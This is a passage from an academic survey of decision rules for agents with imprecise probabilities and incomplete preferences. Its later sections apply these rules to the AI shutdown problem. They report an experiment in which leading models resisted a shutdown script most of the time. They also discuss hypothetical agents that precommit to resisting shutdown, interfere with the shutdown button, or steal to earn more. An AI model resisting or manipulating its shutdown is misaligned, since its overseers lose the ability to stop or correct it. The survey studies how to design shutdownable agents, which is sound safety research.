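Sud proves that the rule works for a series of two-way choices about one proposition. The proof shows that the agent may go either way at the last choice where the break-even probability lies within its range, and that at every earlier choice it must do what is best at that probability. Elga's first bet breaks even when P(H) is 0.6 and the second when P(H) is 0.4, so the agent must treat the first bet as if P(H) were 0.4, and therefore accept it. If the bets came in the opposite order, the agent would have to treat the new first bet as if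 P(H) were 0.6, and accept that one instead. Sud does not find this dependence on order objectionable, but it means that the odds of the last bet, rather than the evidence about H, determine which bet is compulsory.

If we extend the rule to the trade of A for B and then B for A−, the agent must keep A, since trading might lead to A−. Gustafsson's precaution has the same result, but an agent that follows Sud's rule avoids his four-offer pump. The agent could keep A by declining every offer, so no plan that ends with A− or A−− is E-admissible, and the agent declines A− and A−− and takes B.

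### Two draws from Ellsberg's urn

Bradley objects that the rules of Moss, Rinard and Sud all forbid a common pattern of choice that credal sets are often supposed to explain. Someone will draw a marble from Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are each blue or yellow, put it back, and draw again. Before seeing either marble, the agent chooses between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV.

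| Bet | Draw | Red | Blue | Yellow | Expected utility if the chance of blue is b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| II | First | 0 | 1 | 0 | b |
| III | Second | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − b |
| IV | Second | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

The credal set allows any b from 0 to 2/3. Many people choose I and IV, the bets whose chances they know. E-admissibility and maximality permit this when the agent applies them to each choice separately, because I is best if b is at most 1/3 and IV is best if b is at least 1/3.

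An agent that identifies with a value of b below 1/3 chooses I and III, and one that identifies with a value above 1/3 chooses II and IV. To choose I and IV regularly, the agent would have to keep switching functions between the two choices, and Moss rules out systematic switching. On Rinard's view, it is determinately impermissible to prefer I to II and IV to III, because no function supports both preferences. Sud's objection to choosing I and IV is that some other pair of bets is worth more whenever b differs from 1/3.

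When b is exactly 1/3, every pair is worth 1, so all three rules might allow I and IV as a way of breaking ties. Bradley replies that indifference is not the same as a preference for known chances, and that the tie is too fragile to explain the pattern. Suppose the agent must also choose between I and a version of II that pays slightly more than 1 if the marble is blue. Someone who dislikes unknown chances may still choose I. But I and IV were both permitted only at b = 1/3, where the improved II is better than I.

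Bradley adds that the pattern seems just as appealing if the urn holds 89 or 91 marbles, 30 of them red. Someone who expected equal numbers of blue and yellow marbles would not be exactly indifferent in those cases. Experiments by Shawn Curley, Frank Yates and colleagues also count against the tie-breaking explanation.

A defender of the three rules could deny that a rational agent should be free to choose this way. Bradley has no decisive answer, but thinks that the denial undermines the case for credal sets. That seems too strong, because Levi argues for credal sets on the ground that evidence can be too thin to single out one probability function, and his argument would hold even if nobody chose as Ellsberg's subjects do. Instead of denying this freedom, Karge (2021) modifies the supervaluationist rule to accommodate both Elga's bets and Bradley's example. Precise probabilities cannot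 accommodate the pattern either, so going back to them would not help.

Bradley also suggests that it may matter whether the bets depend on one draw or two. The expected totals help to show why:

| Pair | b = 0 | b = 1/3 | b = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I and III | 4/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| I and IV | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II and III | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II and IV | 2/3 | 1 | 4/3 |

Bets II and III offset each other, so together they are worth 1 whatever b is. Suppose II pays an extra 0.01 whatever happens. Then II and III are worth 1.01 under every function, and choosing I and IV is a dominated plan. If both bets depended on the same draw, I and IV would pay exactly 1 and II and III exactly 1.01, so the agent would be turning down a sure gain, as it does when it refuses both of Elga's bets. With separate draws, the gain is only expected, although it becomes almost certain over many repetitions with the same urn.

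The conflict therefore extends beyond the three rules to any rule that forbids dominated plans, since such a rule must forbid I and IV once II carries the bonus. This includes Γ-maximin when the agent looks ahead. Bradley says that Γ-maximin requires I and IV with or without foresight, but that is true only if the agent values each bet separately. If the agent considers its total holdings, as it must to accept both of Elga's bets, the pair I and IV ties with the pair II and III at a lowest expected utility of 1, and the bonus then makes II and III compulsory.

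### Remembering what the agent gave up

Elliott Thornley's Caprice Rule requires an agent to remember the options it has turned down and not to choose anything later that it strictly disprefers to one of them. An agent that has traded A for B may keep B but may not then take A−. Unlike Sud's rule, the Caprice Rule permits the first trade. (Sud uses the same name for a different rule, due to Brian Weatherson.)

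With Elga's bets, the result depends on what counts as turning down an option. If refusing the first bet means turning down only that bet, the agent may refuse both, since it does not prefer the first bet to nothing. To prevent this, the rule has to cover every outcome the agent could have reached. By refusing the first bet, the agent also turned down the sure $5 from accepting both, so it must accept the second.

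On this reading, memory protects the agent even when no first choice is safe. If the agent has put the bonus of 0.1 on f, it must not then take g, because it could have had g with the bonus. In Sud's game show, a contestant who has chosen door 1 may choose door 4 or 6 next, but not door 5.

Thornley argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can work backwards from its later choices. Such an agent moves to a later menu only if at least one result there is no worse than anything it gives up. Suppose the rule forbade X, because the agent had turned down something better, and left only Y, which the agent liked less than X. By transitivity, Y would also be worse than what the agent had turned down. Since every result on the later menu would be worse than something it had given up, the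 agent would not have moved there.

The agent can refuse A− even if the offer comes as a surprise, because it remembers A. But without foresight, the agent may find that the rule forbids every option it has. Suppose that after trading A for B, it unexpectedly loses B and must either take A− or end up with nothing. If it considers ending up with nothing even worse than A−, both options are worse than A, so the rule forbids them.

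### Dynamic strong maximality

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) uses memory only to choose among plans that are otherwise acceptable. Its rule, dynamic strong maximality, permits a plan if:

- the plan is strongly maximal among those still available, and
- no other plan that meets the first condition was more choiceworthy earlier.

After the agent has traded A for B, keeping B and taking A− are both strongly maximal. At the start, however, stopping at B was acceptable, but trading on to A− was not, because the agent could have kept A. The rule therefore requires the agent to stop at B. If B disappeared and the agent had to choose between A− and nothing, A− would be the only strongly maximal option, so the agent could take it.

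Petersen calls an agent "unexploitable" if it is safe from forced losses, and "opportunistic" if it is also safe from permitted losses and forgone gains. The main theorems are as follows:

| How the agent chooses | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong maximality at each menu, without foresight | Certainty, Suzumura consistency | Unexploitable |
| Dynamic strong maximality, as a naive chooser | Certainty, Suzumura consistency | Can reach all the strongly maximal results and no others |
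| Dynamic strong maximality, as a naive chooser | Uncertainty, material planning, stable preferences, plan-independent probabilities | A plan is permissible exactly when its continuation is permissible at the next point |
| Strong maximality, as a sophisticated chooser | Suzumura consistency | Not always opportunistic |
| Dynamic strong maximality, as a sophisticated chooser | Certainty, Suzumura consistency | Reaches a strongly maximal result |
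| Dynamic strong maximality, as a sophisticated chooser | Uncertainty, material planning, stable preferences | A plan is permissible exactly when its continuation is permissible at the next point |

Certainty means that the agent knows the whole tree and the tree has no chance points. Under material planning, a plan specifies what to do in each contingency, and its value is the probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes. Preferences are stable if the agent keeps the same ranking of plans as it moves through the tree. Probabilities are plan-independent if the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

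The first result holds because a trader could force a loss only through a chain of offers, each strictly better than the last, that ended with something worse than the agent had at the start. Suzumura consistency rules out such a cycle. The fourth result holds because strong maximality, like maximality, violates property β, so an option that the full menu would have excluded can be acceptable on a later menu. The condition about earlier choiceworthiness corrects for this.

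Petersen's results for uncertainty assume precise beliefs, so they cover unsettled values but not credal sets. The results for certainty still apply to Elga's bets if we treat each combination of bets as a final outcome, because the agent learns nothing about H while choosing.

Petersen also considers agents that did not foresee some of their options. Such an agent needs transitive preferences for opportunism, since Suzumura consistency is no longer enough. An extended version of the rule forbids the agent from choosing an option if it knew earlier that it could have had a better one. The agent may still miss a gain it did not know was available, but so may an agent with complete preferences.

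### Whether the base rule still matters

The proposals of Moss, Rinard and Sud build on E-admissibility, and those of Thornley and Petersen build on maximality.

| Proposal | What the agent must know or remember | Trade of A for B, then A− | Elga's bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moss | Which function it is using | Keeps A, or stops at B | Accepts at least one |
| Rinard | All the choices that make up the sequence | Making both trades is determinately impermissible | Refusing both is determinately impermissible |
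| Sud | Which choices lie ahead | Keeps A | Accepts the first, and may accept the second |
| Thornley | What it could have had, and which choices lie ahead | Keeps A, or stops at B | Accepts at least one |
| Petersen | Which plans were acceptable earlier, and which choices lie ahead | Keeps A, or stops at B | Accepts at least one |

E-admissibility can also be combined with memory of past choices. Sud describes a rule called Planning, which permits a choice if that choice and the agent's past choices all belong to the same E-admissible plan. When the menu of f, g and h is offered twice, Planning and dynamic strong maximality both prevent the agent from taking h twice. E-admissibility's advantage in that example disappears once the agent remembers its first choice.

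The base rule still affects which undominated results the agent may reach. Petersen's rule lets an agent take h from a single menu, or take f once and h once when the menu is offered twice, but Planning forbids both. Bradley wants to permit options that are nearly best under every function but best under none, and objects that Moss's view excludes them. Moss discusses a gamble of this kind and attributes its appeal to the agent's aversion to risk. Bradley replies that an agent who is neutral about risk may still dislike not knowing the odds.

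The difference can also matter when the agent learns something between choices. In Seidenfeld's coin tree with both mixtures for sale, no E-admissible plan includes the sure 0.05, so Planning rules it out. The Caprice Rule permits it after either heads or tails, because once the coin has landed, no option that the agent turned down is better than 0.05 under every function. To avoid taking 0.05 in both cases, an agent that relies on maximality has to settle on one complete plan before it sees how the coin landed, because remembering what it turned down is not enough.

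### Whether past options should matter

Elga objects to rules that take earlier choices into account. Suppose Sally has refused the first bet and now faces the second. In another situation, she faces only the second bet. Accepting or refusing it would have the same consequences in both situations, so Elga asks how rationality could require different things of her. Sud compares treating the situations differently to honouring sunk costs. The general principle is that an agent should choose as it would if the decision tree started at the present choice. McClennen names this principle Separability but does not accept it. Brian Hedden defends a stronger view, that what an agent is rationally required to do depends only on its present state of mind.

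Bradley rejects the reply that ending up with nothing after turning down $5 is a different result from simply ending up with nothing, because the two differ only in their history and, under Separability, history gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

A resolute chooser answers that adopting a plan gives it a reason to carry the plan out. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object, in a passage Bradley quotes, that it makes little sense to choose against one's preferences to complete a plan. This is a serious objection to a resolute agent with Allais's preferences, because that agent has to take the gamble when it would rather have the million. The objection is much weaker when preferences are incomplete, because an agent that stops at B doesn't go against any preference.

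Bradley develops this point by distinguishing choosing from picking. Buridan's ass has no reason to choose one of two identical haystacks over the other, but it can still pick one. Any way of picking is as good as another when options tie, but Bradley thinks some ways are more rational when options are incomparable, and that the agent should pick in a way that honours the commitments it took on through its earlier choices. The agent can have these commitments without having formed a plan, just as someone who asserts a claim is committed to consequences they have never considered. Separability then applies to choosing but not to picking.

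Bradley admits that such a commitment may have little force on any one occasion, but compares it to regular exercise, where the benefit comes from the policy. This seems a good reason to adopt the policy, but it supports only the claim that taking A− is less favoured, not that it is impermissible. Bradley leaves open which of the two follows from a commitment.

Separability also has a drawback. An agent that must first add a bonus to one of two incomparable bets cannot protect itself from loss by looking ahead. Using the same function for both choices would prevent the loss, and an agent that happened to do so would not violate Separability. But a rule requiring the agent to keep the same function would violate it, because the agent's present choice would then depend on its past one.

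## Artificial agents with incomplete preferences

The dispute over Separability is about what rationality requires. Designers of artificial agents face the more practical question of how an agent will behave once trained, and they may have reasons to want its preferences to be incomplete.

The main reason to give artificial agents incomplete preferences is the shutdown problem. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) describes this as the problem of designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. An agent can usually achieve more of its goal by staying on, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown.

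Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Thirteen AI models worked through maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling them to comply cut this to 2% or less in o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Thorstad thinks this is weak evidence about catastrophes, partly because researchers at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by giving clearer instructions.

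Thornley's theorems suggest that the shutdown problem is hard for any agent with complete preferences. Even if such an agent is indifferent between being shut down early and being shut down late, any small improvement to the later option gives it a reason to resist early shutdown. A designer therefore wants an agent that still lacks a preference after one option improves slightly, like the person choosing between two careers.

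### An agent with no preference about when it shuts down

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. The agent has preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad those trajectories are. In this proposal, preferring an option means always choosing it, and lacking a preference means choosing at random.

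This might seem to imply that the agent would resist shutdown at random. Thornley replies that a competent agent is never certain when it will be shut down, so each of its options gives some probability to every possible length. In one example, an agent cares only about making paperclips:

| Action | Paperclips if it runs for one timestep | Paperclips if it runs for two |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (chance 0.9) | 3 (chance 0.1) |
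| Resist shutdown | 0 (chance 0.1) | 2 (chance 0.9) |

An agent that maximizes the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting yields 1.8 on average and allowing it yields 1.2. A POST-agent is meant to compare the actions one column at a time. Resisting uses up resources, so allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip in each column. The agent never accepts a loss to shift probability between trajectories of different lengths, an attitude Thornley calls Neutrality. For larger menus, Thornley adds a version of maximality in which the agent picks at random from the permitted options.

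Neither maximality nor E-admissibility produces this result when applied to a utility set. To represent a lack of preference between shorter and longer lives, the set must include some functions that reward a longer life and others that penalize it. If a second timestep has no value in itself, resisting shutdown is worth 1.8 and allowing it is worth 1.2. If the second timestep carries a penalty of 2, resisting is worth 0 and allowing is worth 1. Each action is best under some function, so both rules let the agent resist.

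Thornley therefore needs another principle, that an agent with no preference between options prefers not to pay to shift probability between them. Suppose a shop gives away an ice cream and spins a wheel to choose the flavour. A customer with no preference among the flavours would not pay a dollar to bias the wheel. This is convincing if the customer is indifferent, but less so if the flavours are incomparable, because the customer may not have ruled out a utility function on which mint is worth many dollars more than the other flavours. A designer, though, may only need training to be able to instil the principle. Thornley expects training to do so, since an agent that paid to shift probability in this way would be wasting its user's money.

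The resulting agent violates Independence, as Thornley acknowledges. In the example below, X might result from allowing shutdown and Y from resisting it. Z is a life of two timesteps with a total payoff of 1.

| Lottery | Chance of running for only one timestep | Average payoff in that case | Average payoff if it runs for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 1 | 6 |
| Y | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| Even chance of X or Z | 0.4 | 1 | 1.83 |
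| Even chance of Y or Z | 0.1 | 1 | 2.78 |

The agent prefers X to Y. But if a coin toss will decide whether it faces this choice or gets Z, it would like to commit to Y beforehand. For instance, it might build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf. This is called "managing the news". Thornley expects it to cause little trouble, because such commitments use up resources and those that use the fewest are likely to be easy for people to notice.

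With a few further conditions, the agent ranks all the options it will face in deployment by adding up its expected utility for each length, ignoring how likely each length is. Its preferences are incomplete only over options it meets in training. In deployment, maximality and E-admissibility therefore both select the top option in the ranking. This complete ranking violates Independence, so the agent is of the kind that Seidenfeld criticized in 1988.

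Ignoring the chance of shutdown can make the agent reckless. Thornley imagines an agent that can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2. If it is still running at the next timestep, it will earn another $100. Stealing makes shutdown 99% likely and working makes it 1% likely, but the agent steals because stealing brings in a dollar more whether or not it is shut down. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" in lost performance, and that we need better evidence of shutdown resistance to know whether that loss is justified.

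### Learning from people who cannot choose

Incomplete preferences may also matter because people have them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a robot that has to learn a person's utilities from their choices. They prove that if the person is fully rational, the robot always leaves them in control. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot leaves them in control only if it accounts for its uncertainty about their utilities.

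Developers of language models commonly show people two answers and ask which is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone forced to choose between incomparable answers may choose differently the next time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this person will look irrational to a robot that models their preferences as complete, and conclude that the robot should allow for incomplete preferences.

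Letting people answer "I can't compare these" would help, but the robot still couldn't tell whether they follow maximality or E-admissibility, because the two rules give the same results for pairs of options. The robot would have to ask about three or more options at once.

Benavoli and colleagues handle shutdown itself differently from Thornley. They give the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so no amount of success at a task can outweigh it. A 2026 forum post, *Decision theory doesn’t prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, also seeks safety in what an agent prefers, and points out that a utility function can cover an agent's actions as well as the state of the world. Incomplete preferences are therefore one of several possible routes to a safe agent.

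### Whether the gaps would last

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete them. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* applies the argument to shutdown. Let A1 and A2 be outcomes in which nobody presses the shutdown button, with A2 better than A1, and let B1 be an outcome in which someone presses it. The agent can't compare B1 with either of the others.

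Suppose the agent has an even chance of A1 or B1. It may be able to commit in advance to causing a press if it is heading for A1, so that it gets B1, and to preventing the press if it is heading for B1, so that it gets A2. It then has an even chance of B1 or A2. The chance of a press hasn't changed, but A2 has replaced A1. This is better under every function in the agent's utility set, so if making the commitment has no downside, both maximality and E-admissibility forbid leaving the button alone. Neutrality also favours the commitment.

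The agent also has little reason to protect the gaps in its preferences. If it comes to prefer one of two options that it could not rank before, it will not choose anything that its earlier self would have ranked below the alternative.

Thornley answers that a resolute agent can avoid money pumps without completing its preferences, and adds that it matters little whether resoluteness is rational if designers can train agents to be resolute. This reply addresses losses, but the commitment above offers a gain. Thornley also acknowledges a concern that money pumps against Independence might lead neutral agents to change their own preferences.

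*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* discusses a related worry called trammelling, in which the set of options an agent may choose shrinks as it makes repeated choices. In the worst case, an agent that follows dynamic strong maximality would end up behaving as if its preferences were complete. Petersen's conclusions depend on what the agent knows:

| What the agent knows about later choices | Does trammelling occur? |
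|---|---|
| It knows them, or has probabilities for them | No |
| Some take it by surprise, but they lead only to outcomes it already knew about | No |
| Some take it by surprise and lead to new outcomes | Sometimes, within a limit |

The first answer rests on a conceptual argument rather than a theorem. If a mule that can't compare hay with water sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but going to the water would also have been permissible.

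Trammelling can occur in the third case. If an agent has traded A for B and is unexpectedly offered A−, it must keep B because it remembers having had A, even though it can't rank B against A−. To find the limit of trammelling, Petersen sorts outcomes into classes, so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but none in different classes. The agent can always choose among the best outcomes of each class, so with ten classes, at least ten outcomes escape trammelling. For a POST-agent, outcomes of the same length would form a class.

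In the comments, Wentworth objects that this only moves the trammelling to the start, because the agent picks a plan and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete, which might include protecting the shutdown button. Petersen replies that the preference gaps are meant to stop the agent caring about shifts in probability between trajectory lengths, and that Thornley's other conditions are also needed to keep it from protecting the button. Petersen had not yet modelled an agent that meets both sets of conditions.

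In another commenter's example, an agent can keep A or move to B, and can later swap B for an improved A. An agent that foresees this can't simply keep A, because it could get the improved A instead. If moving to B means letting someone press the button, the agent has a reason to interfere with the button even though it has no preference about where it ends up.

Petersen's results seem to establish that some choices of outcome stay open, but a designer also cares about how the agent reaches an outcome. Much depends on which outcomes the agent can't compare, and on whether the routes between them involve the button. This fits Bales's suggestion in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that working out what goals an advanced AI will have is sometimes more useful than modelling its decision procedure.

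### What each rule needs from a built system

A system can apply maximality using only pairwise preferences, without representing any utility or probability functions. To apply E-admissibility, it needs either those functions or enough information about larger menus to replace them.

Thornley's method trains the agent's behaviour and doesn't require the agent to represent a set of functions. The agent gets less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, and it can't observe or remember which lengths it chose before, so it learns to choose between lengths at random. Thornley and several co-authors tested this on simple agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025), and Thornley reports that it worked well there. The method teaches agents to lack a preference between lengths, but it doesn't test maximality against E-admissibility, and no one seems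 to have compared the two rules directly in trained agents yet.

Suppose a system chooses twice from f, g and h, each time picking at random with equal chances for each permitted option. It takes h both times, which is a dominated result, in one case out of nine under maximality and never under E-admissibility. If it instead chooses first between f and h and then between g and h, it takes h both times in a quarter of cases under either rule.

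Neither rule forces a system into a loss, even when offers come as a surprise, so the system needs foresight or memory only to avoid losses that the rule permits. Designers of POST-agents must keep the agent from remembering the lengths it chose in earlier training episodes, but the agent may need to remember the options it turned down earlier in the same task.

E-admissibility has one advantage when an agent faces a choice it didn't foresee partway through a plan. The agent's plan was best under at least one function, and if the agent stored that function, it can use it for the new choice too. For example, an agent that planned to take f could choose as if P(E) were 0.75. An agent that planned to take h from the full menu has no such function. But an agent that keeps using one stored function behaves as if its preferences were complete, which the designer of a POST-agent was trying to avoid.

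### Choosing a rule in advance

A designer usually has to choose an agent's decision rule before knowing which decisions the agent will face. In *Choosing How to Choose* (2025), Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek ask what happens when we use a decision theory to judge policies for making later choices. A theory undermines itself if it forbids every policy that follows it. In an earlier version, *On choosing how to choose* (2023), Pettigrew argued that many alternatives to expected utility theory do not recommend themselves, and that this counts against them.

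Γ-maximin undermines itself in some cases, but maximality and E-admissibility do not, because an agent can follow either of these two rules by always choosing what is best under a single probability function in its credal set, and both rules permit that policy. However, both rules may forbid a policy even though they would permit every individual choice in it.

In the running example, suppose the agent will face just one menu, either f and h or g and h. Both rules permit choosing h from either menu, so the agent could adopt a policy of taking h whichever it faces.

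| Policy | Equally likely menus, P(E) = 0.25 | Equally likely menus, P(E) = 0.75 | First menu 90% likely, P(E) = 0.25 | First menu 90% likely, P(E) = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take h from either menu | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Take f from the first, g from the second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Take f from the first, h from the second | 0.325 | 0.575 | 0.265 | 0.715 |
| Take h from the first, g from the second | 0.575 | 0.325 | 0.435 | 0.385 |

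If the menus are equally likely, taking f or g is worth 0.5 under every function, so both rules forbid always taking h. If the first menu is 90% likely, no single policy is better than always taking h under every function, so maximality permits it. E-admissibility still forbids it because under each function some other policy is better, the third when P(E) is above 0.4 and the fourth when P(E) is below 0.6.

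Pettigrew and colleagues prove general versions of both results. If the menu is independent of the state of the world, E-admissibility permits a policy only if all its choices are best according to a single function in the set, ignoring menus the agent is sure not to face. Maximality is equally strict only if the agent has precise probabilities for the menus, spread over a wide enough range of them. Under these conditions, both rules often forbid a policy of picking at random among permitted options. The paper leaves open how far this version of E-admissibility differs from the view that an agent should have precise probabilities but may choose which ones.

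Pettigrew and colleagues acknowledge the objection that only one menu will come up, so there is nothing to coordinate. This objection is weaker for a designer who will run many copies of an agent, since different copies will face different menus and the results will add up.

These results concern unsettled beliefs, but the argument for E-admissibility also works for a set of utility functions. An agent that uses E-admissibility to choose its own policy will act on one utility function throughout, so its preferences will look complete. This happens even without a trader or money pump. A designer who wants the agent to keep choosing at random between lengths would therefore have to stop it from applying the rule to its own policy.

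Thornley's neutral agents face a more serious version of the problem. Pettigrew and colleagues show that any theory that violates Independence undermines itself for some probabilities over future decisions. In the coin-toss example, a neutral agent will choose X when offered X or Y, but beforehand it prefers a policy of choosing Y. If Y means resisting shutdown, the designer must ensure the agent cannot choose its own policy in advance.
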